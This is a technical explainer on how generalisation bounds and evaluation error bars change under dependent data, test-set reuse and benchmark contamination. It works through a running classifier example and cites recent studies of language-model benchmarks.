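# How generalisation bounds change when the IID and Markov assumptions change

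## What a generalisation bound promises and where its proof uses each assumption

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's expected error on new data. It is the model's average error on the data in hand plus a margin, and it holds with a stated probability because any sample can be unrepresentative. Statistical learning theory, the field that studies when a rule fitted to past examples will work on future ones, has produced such bounds since Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed its basic tools around 1970. Leslie Valiant's 1984 name for the framework, "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning, describes a guarantee that the answer is roughly right most of the time.

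Most of these bounds assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and knowing one gives no information about the others. Many results about sequential decisions assume the Markov property, which means that, given the present state, the past gives no further information about the future. Data from deployed systems often violate both assumptions. Cases arrive in bursts, one customer can produce dozens of them, and next year's customers differ from this year's. When an assumption fails, the bound may still hold, hold for a different quantity, or guarantee nothing, depending on which step of the proof used the assumption.

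### Risk, empirical risk and failure probability

An example is an input X together with its correct label Y, and some unknown distribution P generates such pairs. A model h turns an input into a predicted label. A loss function scores the prediction; the simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The risk of the model is its expected loss on new data from P:

R(h) = E[ loss of h on (X, Y) ]

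With the zero-one loss, the risk is just the long-run error rate. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss on the n examples in hand, and anybody can compute that. A generalisation bound connects the two. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + margin

where the margin depends on n and on δ, the failure probability. Guedj (2026), in *On generalisation and learning*, describes δ as the probability of "being misled by the training set". The chance is over the draw of the data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, warns that the usual way of writing the inequality hides this: the risk of a given model is a fixed number, and the random quantity is the empirical risk, which may come out too low. If a hundred teams each collected their own sample and computed a bound at δ = 0.05, one would expect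 at most about five of them to end up with a limit below the true risk. No team could tell from its own data whether it was one of the five.

A bound is vacuous if the margin raises the limit on an error rate to 100% or more. Such a bound is true but useless, because every model satisfies it.

The running example is a company that tests a fixed classifier on 10,000 logged cases and finds 200 errors, so the empirical risk is 2%. The company wants an upper bound on the true error rate and accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails.

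### The bound for one fixed model

Let Zᵢ be the loss on case i, which is 1 if the classifier errs and 0 if it does not. The standard derivation uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963.

The centring line comes first. Each loss has the risk as its expected value:

E[Zᵢ] = R(h) for every i

So the empirical risk equals the risk on average, but we still have to limit how far below the risk it can fall. We call this shortfall ε.

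Next comes an exponential. For any positive number λ, the shortfall R(h) − R̂(h) reaches ε exactly when exp(λ·Σ(R(h) − Zᵢ)) reaches exp(λnε). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expected value divided by c. (It shares a name with the Markov property and has nothing else to do with it here.) Hence

P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[ exp(λ(R(h) − Z₁)) × … × exp(λ(R(h) − Zₙ)) ]

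The expected value of a product of n terms is hard to handle. The factorisation line turns it into a product of n expected values:

E[ exp(λ(R(h) − Z₁)) × … × exp(λ(R(h) − Zₙ)) ] = E[exp(λ(R(h) − Z₁))] × … × E[exp(λ(R(h) − Zₙ))]

Now Hoeffding's lemma deals with each factor separately. Any variable with mean zero and a range of width one satisfies E[exp(λV)] ≤ exp(λ²/8). The right-hand side becomes exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

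R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For the company's classifier, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0 and 2n is 20,000, so the margin is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. The true error rate is at most 3.2%, unless the sample was one of the unlucky 5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

This bound is loose because Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest variance that a variable on this range can have. For a zero-one loss, that is the variance at an error rate of 50%, and a classifier that errs on 2% of cases has a much smaller variance. Seldin also presents the kl inequality, which uses the actual distribution of zero-one losses and, for 200 errors in 10,000 cases, puts the limit at about 2.4%. It also assumes that the cases are independent. Hoeffding's version has the advantage that n and δ each appear explicitly and only once, so it is easy to trace how a change of assumption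 affects the margin.

### The best of M models

Suppose instead that the company trained 1,000 candidate classifiers on other data, tested them all on the same 10,000 cases and kept the one with the fewest errors, which again had an error rate of 2%. The 1.2-point margin does not apply to the selected classifier. Seldin compares this to selecting an archer for a competition by asking each candidate to shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will have a lucky shot and be selected.

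He also gives an extreme case, in which the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, of whom n are sampled, and the candidates are all possible assignments of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. Some candidate fits the sample perfectly, but its predictions for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, are no better than guesses. Its empirical risk is therefore zero, while its risk is at least 25%.

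The remedy is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Allow each of the M candidates a failure probability of δ/M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, all M bounds hold at once, and so the bound holds for whichever candidate the company picks:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ) for every h among the M candidates

With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(M/δ) is about 9.9 and the margin is about 2.2 points, so the upper bound on the winner's error rate is 4.2%. The margin grows slowly with M, and a million candidates would raise it to only 2.9 points. In the birthday example, though, M is 2^(2n), and the margin exceeds 80 points however large n is.

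The union bound holds for any events, so the sum of the chances is an upper limit even if the candidates are near copies of one another and however the cases depend on each other. The proof uses its statistical assumptions only in the one-model bound applied to each term of the sum.

### Four claims inside "IID"

Taken literally, IID means that the examples in the sample are independent of each other and share one distribution. Someone who uses the bound to vouch for a deployed system also assumes that the deployment data share that distribution and that the test data are independent of the model. These four assumptions enter the argument at different places and have different consequences when they fail.

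The proof uses independence among the examples at the factorisation line. Seldin stresses that without independence the bound itself can fail as well as the proof, since one can construct dependent variables whose average never approaches its expected value. A simple example is a log that contains a single case copied 10,000 times. The empirical risk is then either 0% or 100%, but the formula would still give a margin of 1.2 percentage points.

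Some kinds of dependence do not weaken a bound. If the company draws its cases without replacement from a finite pool, the draws depend on each other, but Hoeffding's bound on the pool's average still holds unchanged. A run of errors early in the draw leaves fewer errors in the pool, which pulls the sample average back. Dependence is dangerous when it makes errors arrive together. Similarity between examples does not imply dependence. As *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) points out, independence is a property of the sampling, so one can draw independent samples from a set whose members are all alike.

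The proof uses the assumption that the examples share one distribution at the centring line, where every Zᵢ has the same expected value. Suppose the classifier's true error rate climbed steadily from 0% to 4% while the company was logging. The factorisation line still holds because the cases are still independent, and Hoeffding's lemma applies to each case around its own mean. Alquier (2021) notes in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that most such proofs still work if R(h) is defined as the average of the individual risks. So the 3.2% limit still applies to the average error rate over the logging period, which was 2%, but not to the rate on the last day, which was 4%.

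The proof does not use the assumption that deployment data come from the same distribution as the log. A reader relies on it afterwards, when treating R(h), an expected value under that distribution, as the error rate in use. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, notes that a related theorem for finite classes holds for every distribution, but only if training and test data come from the same one. *VC Theory Overview*, an introductory post, places the assumption in the definition of error, which refers to the distribution behind the training data. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. The effect of such a shift can exceed any margin, and collecting more cases from the old source does not reduce it.

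The proof uses the remaining assumption, that the test data are independent of the model, in both the centring line and the factorisation line. For a fixed model, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) observes, estimating the error is ordinary mean estimation. If the model was learned from the same data, every Zᵢ depends on the whole dataset through h. The expected loss on a training case is then typically lower than the risk. The losses are also no longer independent, even when the examples are, which is why *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) rules out applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the training error. Seldin's test is to replace a case with a fresh one, which may change the model if the case was used in training but not if it was held out. The union bound allows the model to be chosen using the data, but introduces a ln M term into the bound.

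### Proofs for very large classes of models

A neural network has so many possible parameter settings that the ln M term makes the bound too large to be useful. Two families of proofs replace ln M with another term, and both assume independence at some step.

PAC-Bayes bounds concern a probability distribution over models instead of a single one. The analyst fixes a distribution π, the prior, before seeing the data, and may then choose any distribution ρ, the posterior, afterwards. The price of the choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), a measure of how far ρ has moved from π. Alquier's proof begins with a single fixed model and uses the factorisation line and Hoeffding's lemma to get

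E[ exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h))) ] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))

The next step averages both sides over the prior. Since π does not depend on the data, the averages over models and over data can trade places. Then comes the change of measure, a formula due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any bounded function f of the model, the logarithm of the prior average of exp(f) equals the largest value, over all choices of ρ, of the posterior average of f minus KL(ρ‖π). Markov's inequality finishes the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once,

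average risk under ρ ≤ average empirical risk under ρ + λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ

We can check this with 1,000 candidates of equal prior weight and a ρ that puts all its weight on one of them. The divergence is then ln 1,000, the best λ is about 890, and the margin is 2.2 points, the same as before.

The change of measure is an identity about distributions over models and doesn't involve the sample, so it doesn't require independence. Alquier notes that the proof uses the IID assumption only to justify Hoeffding's inequality or a close relative, so the rest of the proof works unchanged for dependent data if a similar inequality is available. He lists versions for time series, Markov chains and martingales (sequences in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present one).

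Rademacher bounds handle an infinite class more directly, by bounding G, the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over all models in the class. Cuzzolin's outline starts with McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one example changes G by at most 1/n, so if the examples are independent, the inequality implies that G stays close to its expected value. The expected value must still be bounded, and it depends on the unknown distribution P.

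To remove P, the proof introduces a ghost sample, a hypothetical second dataset of n examples from the same distribution. The average loss on the ghost sample replaces the risk, so G becomes a comparison between two samples. The proof then swaps the i-th real example with the i-th ghost example. If the pairs are independent and both members of each pair have the same distribution, swapping doesn't change the joint distribution of the data, so a coin toss can decide each swap. The expected value of G is then at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how closely the models' losses can correlate with n random signs. A class that can fit random signs well has a high complexity and therefore a wide margin.

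If case 5,001 depends on case 5,000, replacing only case 5,001 with its ghost twin produces a sequence that the real process might almost never generate, so the coin tosses are no longer justified. A Rademacher proof therefore uses independence twice, in McDiarmid's inequality and in the ghost-sample step, and a version for dependent data has to change both. The classical proof by Vapnik and Chervonenkis also relies on a ghost sample. Even an infinite class can produce only finitely many patterns of labels on the 2n cases in the two samples, and a union bound over these patterns completes the proof.

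### The Markov property

Independence forbids any connection between cases. The Markov property allows a connection and restricts its form. Let S₁, S₂, … be the states of a process at successive steps. The process is a Markov chain if, at every step t,

P( Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Sₜ₋₁, …, S₁ ) = P( Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ )

Suppose the company's cases are taken in order of arrival, and the state is the outcome of each case, correct or wrong. After a correct case the next one is wrong with probability 1%, and after a wrong case the next one is wrong with probability 51%. In the long run the classifier still errs on 2% of cases, as before, but now the errors come in clusters. Two neighbouring cases are both wrong with probability 0.02 × 0.51, or about 1%. The factorisation line, which assumes independence, would give 0.04%.

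The connection between errors fades quickly here. Ten steps after an error, the chance of another is 2.1%, close to the long-run rate. This kind of fading makes a bound for dependent data possible. It also leads to the idea of an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same margin.

If both probabilities in the example are 2%, the outcomes are IID. An IID sequence is therefore a special case of a Markov chain in which the next state does not depend on the present one.

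Whether a process is Markov depends on what the state contains. Suppose the operators restart the classifier whenever the last three outcomes were all errors. After an error, the chance of another now depends on the two outcomes before it, so the process is no longer Markov if the state holds only the latest outcome. If the state holds the last three outcomes, the process is Markov again, with eight states instead of two. Similarly, any process with k steps of memory becomes Markov if the state holds the last k observations, but the number of states grows quickly, and ten yes-or-no outcomes already make 1,024. A state that holds the entire history makes every process Markov, but this is useless for estimation because no state ever occurs twice.

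Stationarity and ergodicity are often assumed along with the Markov property, but neither follows from it. A process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time. It is ergodic if averages over one long run approach the corresponding expected values. A chain whose error probabilities jump after a software update can be Markov but is not stationary. A chain that repeats its first outcome forever is Markov, and it is also stationary if that first outcome is wrong with probability 2%. But it is not ergodic, because any single log of it has an error rate of 0% or 100%, as in the copied case earlier. Conversely, the outcomes of the classifier with the restart rule can be stationary and ergodic after it has run for a long time, even though they are not Markov when taken one at a time. Anyone who replaces "IID" with "Markov" in a bound should therefore check separately that the new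 assumptions ensure a common distribution and that one log is enough to learn from.

### Relaxing, adding, and the order of work

To relax an assumption is to replace it with one that more processes satisfy. The usual sequence runs from IID to Markov to general dependence. At each stage the guarantee covers more situations, but usually the margin widens or the bound includes a new constant that has to be estimated, such as the rate at which the process's dependence on its past decays. Some limit on the dependence must remain, because unrestricted dependence would allow a sample that is one case copied 10,000 times, for which no useful bound exists. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls IID a strong assumption and adds that, without any such assumption, "we would be dead in the water".

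Adding the Markov assumption gives a stronger guarantee. The analyst starts with a process in which the whole history may matter and assumes that a compact state is enough to predict what comes next. With ten possible observations per step, a 20-step task has 10²⁰ possible histories, but a Markov state that holds only the latest observation has ten possible values, so learning what to do in each takes far less data. If the state leaves out something that matters, however, the stronger guarantee doesn't apply to the real process.

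The steps come in the same order in both directions. We can show all of them with a small relaxation that keeps the company's fixed classifier but replaces independence with the weaker assumption that the losses on any two cases are uncorrelated.

1. List the assumptions, each with the line that uses it. For the fixed classifier these are the four claims above, together with a loss that stays between 0 and 1.

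2. Replace one assumption and leave the others alone. The factorisation line now fails, because it requires all 10,000 cases to be independent jointly, and a lack of correlation between pairs does not guarantee that.

3. Recompute the guarantee from the broken line onwards. Chebyshev's inequality can take over: an average strays from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most its variance divided by ε². Variances of uncorrelated losses add up, and a zero-one loss has a variance of at most 1/4, so the margin is √(1/(4nδ)). That is 2.2 points where Hoeffding's was 1.2. (The match with the figure for 1,000 candidates is an accident.) The difference grows as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's margin is 1.9 points and Chebyshev's is 15.8. One of Alquier's bounds for time series has the same 1/δ under the square root, and for the same reason: its proof controls a variance instead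 of an exponential.

4. Check the new assumption against the data. In the two-state chain above, the losses on neighbouring cases have a correlation of 0.5, so a log from that process should expose the false assumption quickly. A correlation near zero between neighbours would be weaker evidence, since cases a week apart might still be related.

5. Report the new limit along with what it depends on. Here the company could state that the error rate is at most 4.2%, with a 5% chance that the sample misled it, provided that losses on different cases are uncorrelated, that the model was fixed before the test, and that future cases come from the same distribution as the logged ones.

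## Related test items and reused test sets

In the simplest form of dependence, test cases come in groups. Ten exam questions may refer to one passage, hundreds of scans may come from one hospital, and a coding benchmark may contain several variants of one task. A classifier that misreads the passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. We can still compute a useful margin as long as the groups are independent. The next section covers dependence over time, which isn't confined to separate groups.

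### The design effect

Suppose n cases form groups of m, every loss has variance σ², and any two losses in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of one group's total loss is mσ² from the individual cases plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Variances of independent groups add up, so

variance of the average loss = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor on the right is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes the design effect from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling.

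Suppose the company's 10,000 cases came from 1,000 customers with 10 cases each, and ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The standard error of the 2% error rate is therefore √5.5, or about 2.3, times as large, rising from 0.14 to 0.33 percentage points. The 10,000 cases are as informative as about 1,800 independent ones. If ρ were 1, each customer would count as a single case.

Large groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation within them is slight. With 20 hospitals, 500 cases from each and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 26, so the 10,000 logged cases provide about as much information as 385 independent cases.

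### Dependency graphs

The design effect corrects a variance, but Hoeffding's bound relies on bounding an exponential moment, so the company can't replace 10,000 with 1,800 in its margin formula and keep the guarantee. Svante Janson published a valid version of the bound for dependent data in 2004, and *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys the results that grew out of it.

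Draw a point for every case and join two points if the cases may depend on each other. The drawing is a dependency graph if any two sets of cases with no line between them are independent. Now colour the points so that no two joined points share a colour. Cases of one colour are independent, so the factorisation line holds within each colour. Because the exponential function is convex, the proof can replace the exponential of the whole sum by a weighted average of exponentials, one for each colour, and apply Hoeffding's lemma to each. With χ colours the result is

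R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( χ ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Janson's inequality in effect divides the sample size by χ, the fractional chromatic number. This is the smallest total number of colours needed when a point may split its weight among several colours. For example, five cases in a ring, each dependent on its two neighbours, need three whole colours but only 2.5 fractional ones.

For the company, each group of 10 cases needs ten colours, and all the groups can share the same ten. So χ = 10, the margin rises from 1.2 to about 3.9 points, and the upper limit on the error rate is 5.9%, the same as 1,000 independent cases would give. The bound is more pessimistic than the design effect because the graph shows only which cases may depend on each other, not how strongly, so the bound must allow for perfect correlation within groups.

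The company can avoid part of the 3.9 points by using the kl inequality instead of Hoeffding's. If it treats each customer's average loss as one observation between 0 and 1, it has 1,000 independent observations. The kl inequality holds for such averages too, and it puts the limit at about 3.3%, again without any assumption about ρ. Most of the gap between 3.3% and 5.9% arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variance of a 50% error rate.

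The graph is more useful when groups overlap, for instance when cases may share a customer, a hospital or a scanner. Zhang and Amini point out that χ is at most one plus the largest number of lines at any point. If no case has lines to more than 30 others, the company's margin is at most 6.8 points. If every case may depend on every other, χ equals n, the margin is 122 points and the bound is vacuous.

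### Clustered standard errors in language-model evaluation

Most evaluators report a standard error instead of a bound. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction for groups from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. It needs neither equal group sizes nor a common ρ:

(clustered SE)² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If a model tends to do well on some passages and badly on others, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller computed both errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

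| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,000 questions |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 700 questions |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 questions |

The correction differs greatly between the two reading benchmarks, so the type of task is not enough to predict it. Miller concludes that the published error bars for the Llama 3 models on reading comprehension are probably too narrow. Several sampled answers to one question also form a group, and treating them as separate questions makes the error bars too narrow in the same way.

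A clustered standard error has no finite-sample guarantee, because it relies on an approximation that needs many groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. The 20 hospitals would be too few, however many scans each supplied. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

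Later work has extended the method. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits one statistical model to many language models at once, but it assumes that all groups are equally correlated, which Miller's formula does not require. The software library *evalci* (2026) computes error bars by resampling whole groups instead of single items. All of these methods require the evaluator to know which items belong together.

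### When developers reuse a test set

The model can also depend on the test items. The union bound covers the best of M candidates if the developer fixed all M before seeing any score. In practice, a developer tests a model, looks at the score and builds the next one in response. The list of candidates then depends on the test data, so M has to count every model the developer might have built under any possible sequence of scores, not just the models actually built.

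A score on 10,000 test cases has 10,001 possible values, so a developer who uses a fixed rule to choose each model from the earlier scores could arrive at up to 10,001⁹⁹ different hundredth models. A union bound over all these possible models gives a margin of 21 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for 100 models fixed in advance. Testing each model on its own fresh batch of 100 cases would hardly help, since the margin would still be 19.5 points.

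Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, established how quickly reusing a test set weakens its guarantee. To keep the margin constant over m models fixed in advance, the test set must grow in proportion to ln m. If each model may depend on the exact scores of earlier ones, the test set must grow in proportion to m in the worst case. Adding random noise to every reported score reduces this to roughly √m.

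An analyst can reach the worst case without intending to, as an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows. The experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random attributes, and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then classified cases by a vote of the 500 strongest. This classifier scored over 63% on the test set, which was 13 points too high, although Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 cases is 1.2 points. Each attribute was only slightly associated with the test labels, by chance, but the vote combined 500 of these associations.

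Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that sits between the analyst and the test set. If a model's training and test scores are close, it returns only the training score. Otherwise it returns the test score with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the same experiment, although they ran it with smaller settings than their proof requires.

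A simpler repair is to tell the developer only whether each model beat the best one so far. With 100 submissions, this reduces the number of possible models from 10,001⁹⁹ to about 2¹⁰⁰, and the company's margin from 21 to 6 points. Capping the number of improvements reduces the margin further. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. On 5,000 test cases, their two-sided margin was 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With the same limits, the company's 10,000 cases would give a one-sided margin of 3.3 points at the seventh. AI research agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

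### How much reuse has inflated scores

Ordinary tuning on the test set seems to do far less harm than the worst case allows. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they sampled 30 training configurations at random and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set. Selecting on the test set raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a much smaller language benchmark. The models' rankings hardly changed because every model gained about the same amount.

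That is reassuring for a leaderboard but less so for the company, which needs an error rate rather than a ranking. Random search also ignores earlier scores, so the study measured selection among 30 candidates, not the adaptive reuse that Dwork and colleagues worried about. Bertran and colleagues suggest why adaptive reuse may also do little harm. A fresh agent without access to the validation data could usually reproduce a successful strategy from a 32-token prompt, so the strategy could not have encoded many details of those data. But when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

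Leaderboards that report many criteria leak more information about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the test set size needed for k submissions rises from the order of log k to the order of √k once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k. They then attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of two existing models. The gap between reused and held-out scores, taken at the 90th percentile of trials on each benchmark and averaged over the four, was 4.1 points when the attacker was shown only new best overall scores. It was 8.4 points when the attacker was shown the task-by-task results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

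The number of submissions matters most when the test set is small. The ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Even if the entrants had fixed all 10,000 entries in advance, the union bound would give a margin of 25 percentage points. Undisclosed submissions are a bigger problem, because a reader can't compute M. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), choosing among ten variants raised the top score by about 100 Arena points.

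Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, handles test-set reuse by splitting its test data. Entrants see live scores on one part and final scores on the other after the competition closes. *AIRA_2* (2026) applies the same separation to an AI research agent, which uses one dataset to search and another to select its final model.

### Test items in the training data

If test items leak into the training data, limiting the feedback doesn't help, since the model has already seen the answers. Leakage also gives no value of M or χ to put into the formula. Suppose a fraction c of the company's cases had leaked, regardless of difficulty, and the classifier got all of those right. Its error rate on new cases would then be about 2%/(1 − c). This is 4% if half the cases leaked, and it exceeds the reported limit of 3.2% once c passes about 38%.

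Leaks on this scale occur. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large public training corpus and found 27.7% of the items in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Finding an item in a corpus does not show that it raised a model's score, however. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by fine-tuning one model on clean data and another on clean data plus three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated model scored 53.3% on average, and the clean model scored 42.5%. The exposure was deliberate and repeated, so an accidental leak would probably have a smaller effect.

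SWE-bench Verified is a major coding benchmark made up of 500 real bugs from public software projects. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of these leaks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic instead screened the items for signs of memorisation and excluded the suspicious ones from its headline figures.

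Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated the inflation by checking whether a project was in a model's training data and whether the fix was still in the code at the training cutoff. Without the flagged items, the success rates of the top ten submissions on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% of their original value. The loss attributed to contamination shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. Some of the loss may instead arise because many of the remaining items are bugs whose fixes programmers later rewrote, and those may be harder. The detection method also relies on an independence assumption, since it treats snippets of code from one project as independent trials. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicates to make that roughly true.

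The dependable solution is to test on new items, written or collected after the model's training ended. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) does this by regularly adding new text. Keeping a test private is weaker protection than it seems. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private medical benchmark whose questions never leaked, but which was built from published case reports that were in the training data. A search for matching text would not detect this. Even new items can follow a pattern so common in the training data that a model gets them right without the reasoning they are meant to test. For this problem, *Benchmark Contamination* proposes changing names and numbers in the items, under rules fixed before scoring, and reporting scores on both the original and changed versions.

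Fresh items restore independence, but they can be faulty. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported an audit, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions or accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

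## Data collected over time: recomputing the bound with blocks and spectral gaps

Cases collected over time rarely fall into independent groups. Each case may depend on the one before it and, through that one, on every earlier case. A dependency graph would then join every pair of cases, and Janson's bound would be vacuous. To get a useful bound, we have to use the fact that dependence usually weakens as cases get further apart in time.

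Even short-range dependence matters if the formula doesn't account for it. In a simulation in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026), values more than ten steps apart were independent, but the average of 360 values was still off by 0.10 in 6.8% of 20,000 runs. For independent values the probability is 0.15%, so the dependence made an error this large 45 times as likely.

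### How fast a sequence forgets

Suppose that at each step the company's classifier repeats its last outcome with probability λ, and otherwise draws a new outcome, which is an error with probability 2%. From here on, λ means this probability, not the free parameter in Hoeffding's proof. The long-run error rate is 2% for every λ below 1. At λ = 0.5 this is the two-state chain described earlier. At λ = 0.9 errors come in runs of about ten. At λ = 0.99 the runs last about a hundred cases, so the 200 errors in the log could be two runs.

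The chain's matrix of transition probabilities has two eigenvalues, 1 and λ. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to the long-run proportions, which stay the same from step to step. Each step shrinks any departure from those proportions, multiplying it by λ. So k steps after an error, the chance of another is 2% + 98% × λᵏ.

The spectral gap of this chain is 1 − λ. It is 1 when outcomes are independent and close to 0 when the dependence between outcomes fades slowly.

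The mixing time measures the same thing in steps. *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (Paulin, 2012) defines it as the number of steps needed for the chain's distribution to come within 1/4 of the long-run one in total variation distance, whatever the starting state. Here the distance is largest when the chain starts from an error, and after k steps it is 0.98 × λᵏ. The mixing time is therefore 2 steps at λ = 0.5, 13 at 0.9 and 136 at 0.99.

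The mixing coefficient β(k) also applies to processes that are not Markov. Take everything up to some moment as the past, and consider all events that concern only steps at least k later. For a given past, find the event whose probability changes most when we learn that past. β(k) is the size of this change, averaged over pasts:

β(k) = E[ max over events A of | P(A | past) − P(A) | ]

A stationary process is β-mixing if β(k) goes to zero as k grows. In the two-state chain, β(k) = 0.0392 × λᵏ. The factor is small because 98% of pasts end in a correct case, and knowing this barely changes the prediction of what comes next. β(k) also decays exponentially for other processes. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses an upper limit of the form C × |λ|ᵏ for Markov chains. In *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, Metakalard, Lauer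 and colleagues (2026) list stable linear systems among the processes that satisfy such a limit.

Learning is possible without any such rate. *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009), an annotated bibliography that its author still updates, cites a 2010 proof by Adams and Nobel that, for a class of finite VC dimension (a measure of how many labellings the class can produce), empirical risks converge to true risks under any ergodic process. But the convergence may be arbitrarily slow, so the company needs a rate of forgetting to calculate a margin for 10,000 cases.

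### Cutting the log into blocks

The standard method for β-mixing data comes from *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (Yu, 1994). It replaces the dependent sequence with independent blocks and adds the resulting error to the failure probability. *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) uses this method to extend the Rademacher proof to dependent data.

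We cut the n cases into 2μ consecutive blocks of a cases each, so n = 2aμ, and set the even-numbered blocks aside for now. Gaps of a cases separate the μ odd-numbered blocks, so these blocks should be nearly independent of each other if a is large.

The proof next replaces the odd blocks with independent blocks, each with the same distribution as the one it replaces. By Yu's lemma, this changes the probability of any event by at most β(a) for each of the μ − 1 gaps, or (μ − 1)β(a) in total. Dependence inside a block doesn't matter, because the proof treats the block's average loss as a single observation between 0 and 1.

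The factorisation line holds for the μ independent averages, and Hoeffding's bound applies with μ in place of n. The even blocks then come back in. If the average over the whole log falls short of the risk by ε, at least one of the two halves must fall short by ε, so the union bound doubles both the exponential and the mixing cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model h in the class,

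R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + complexity + √( ln(2/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a)

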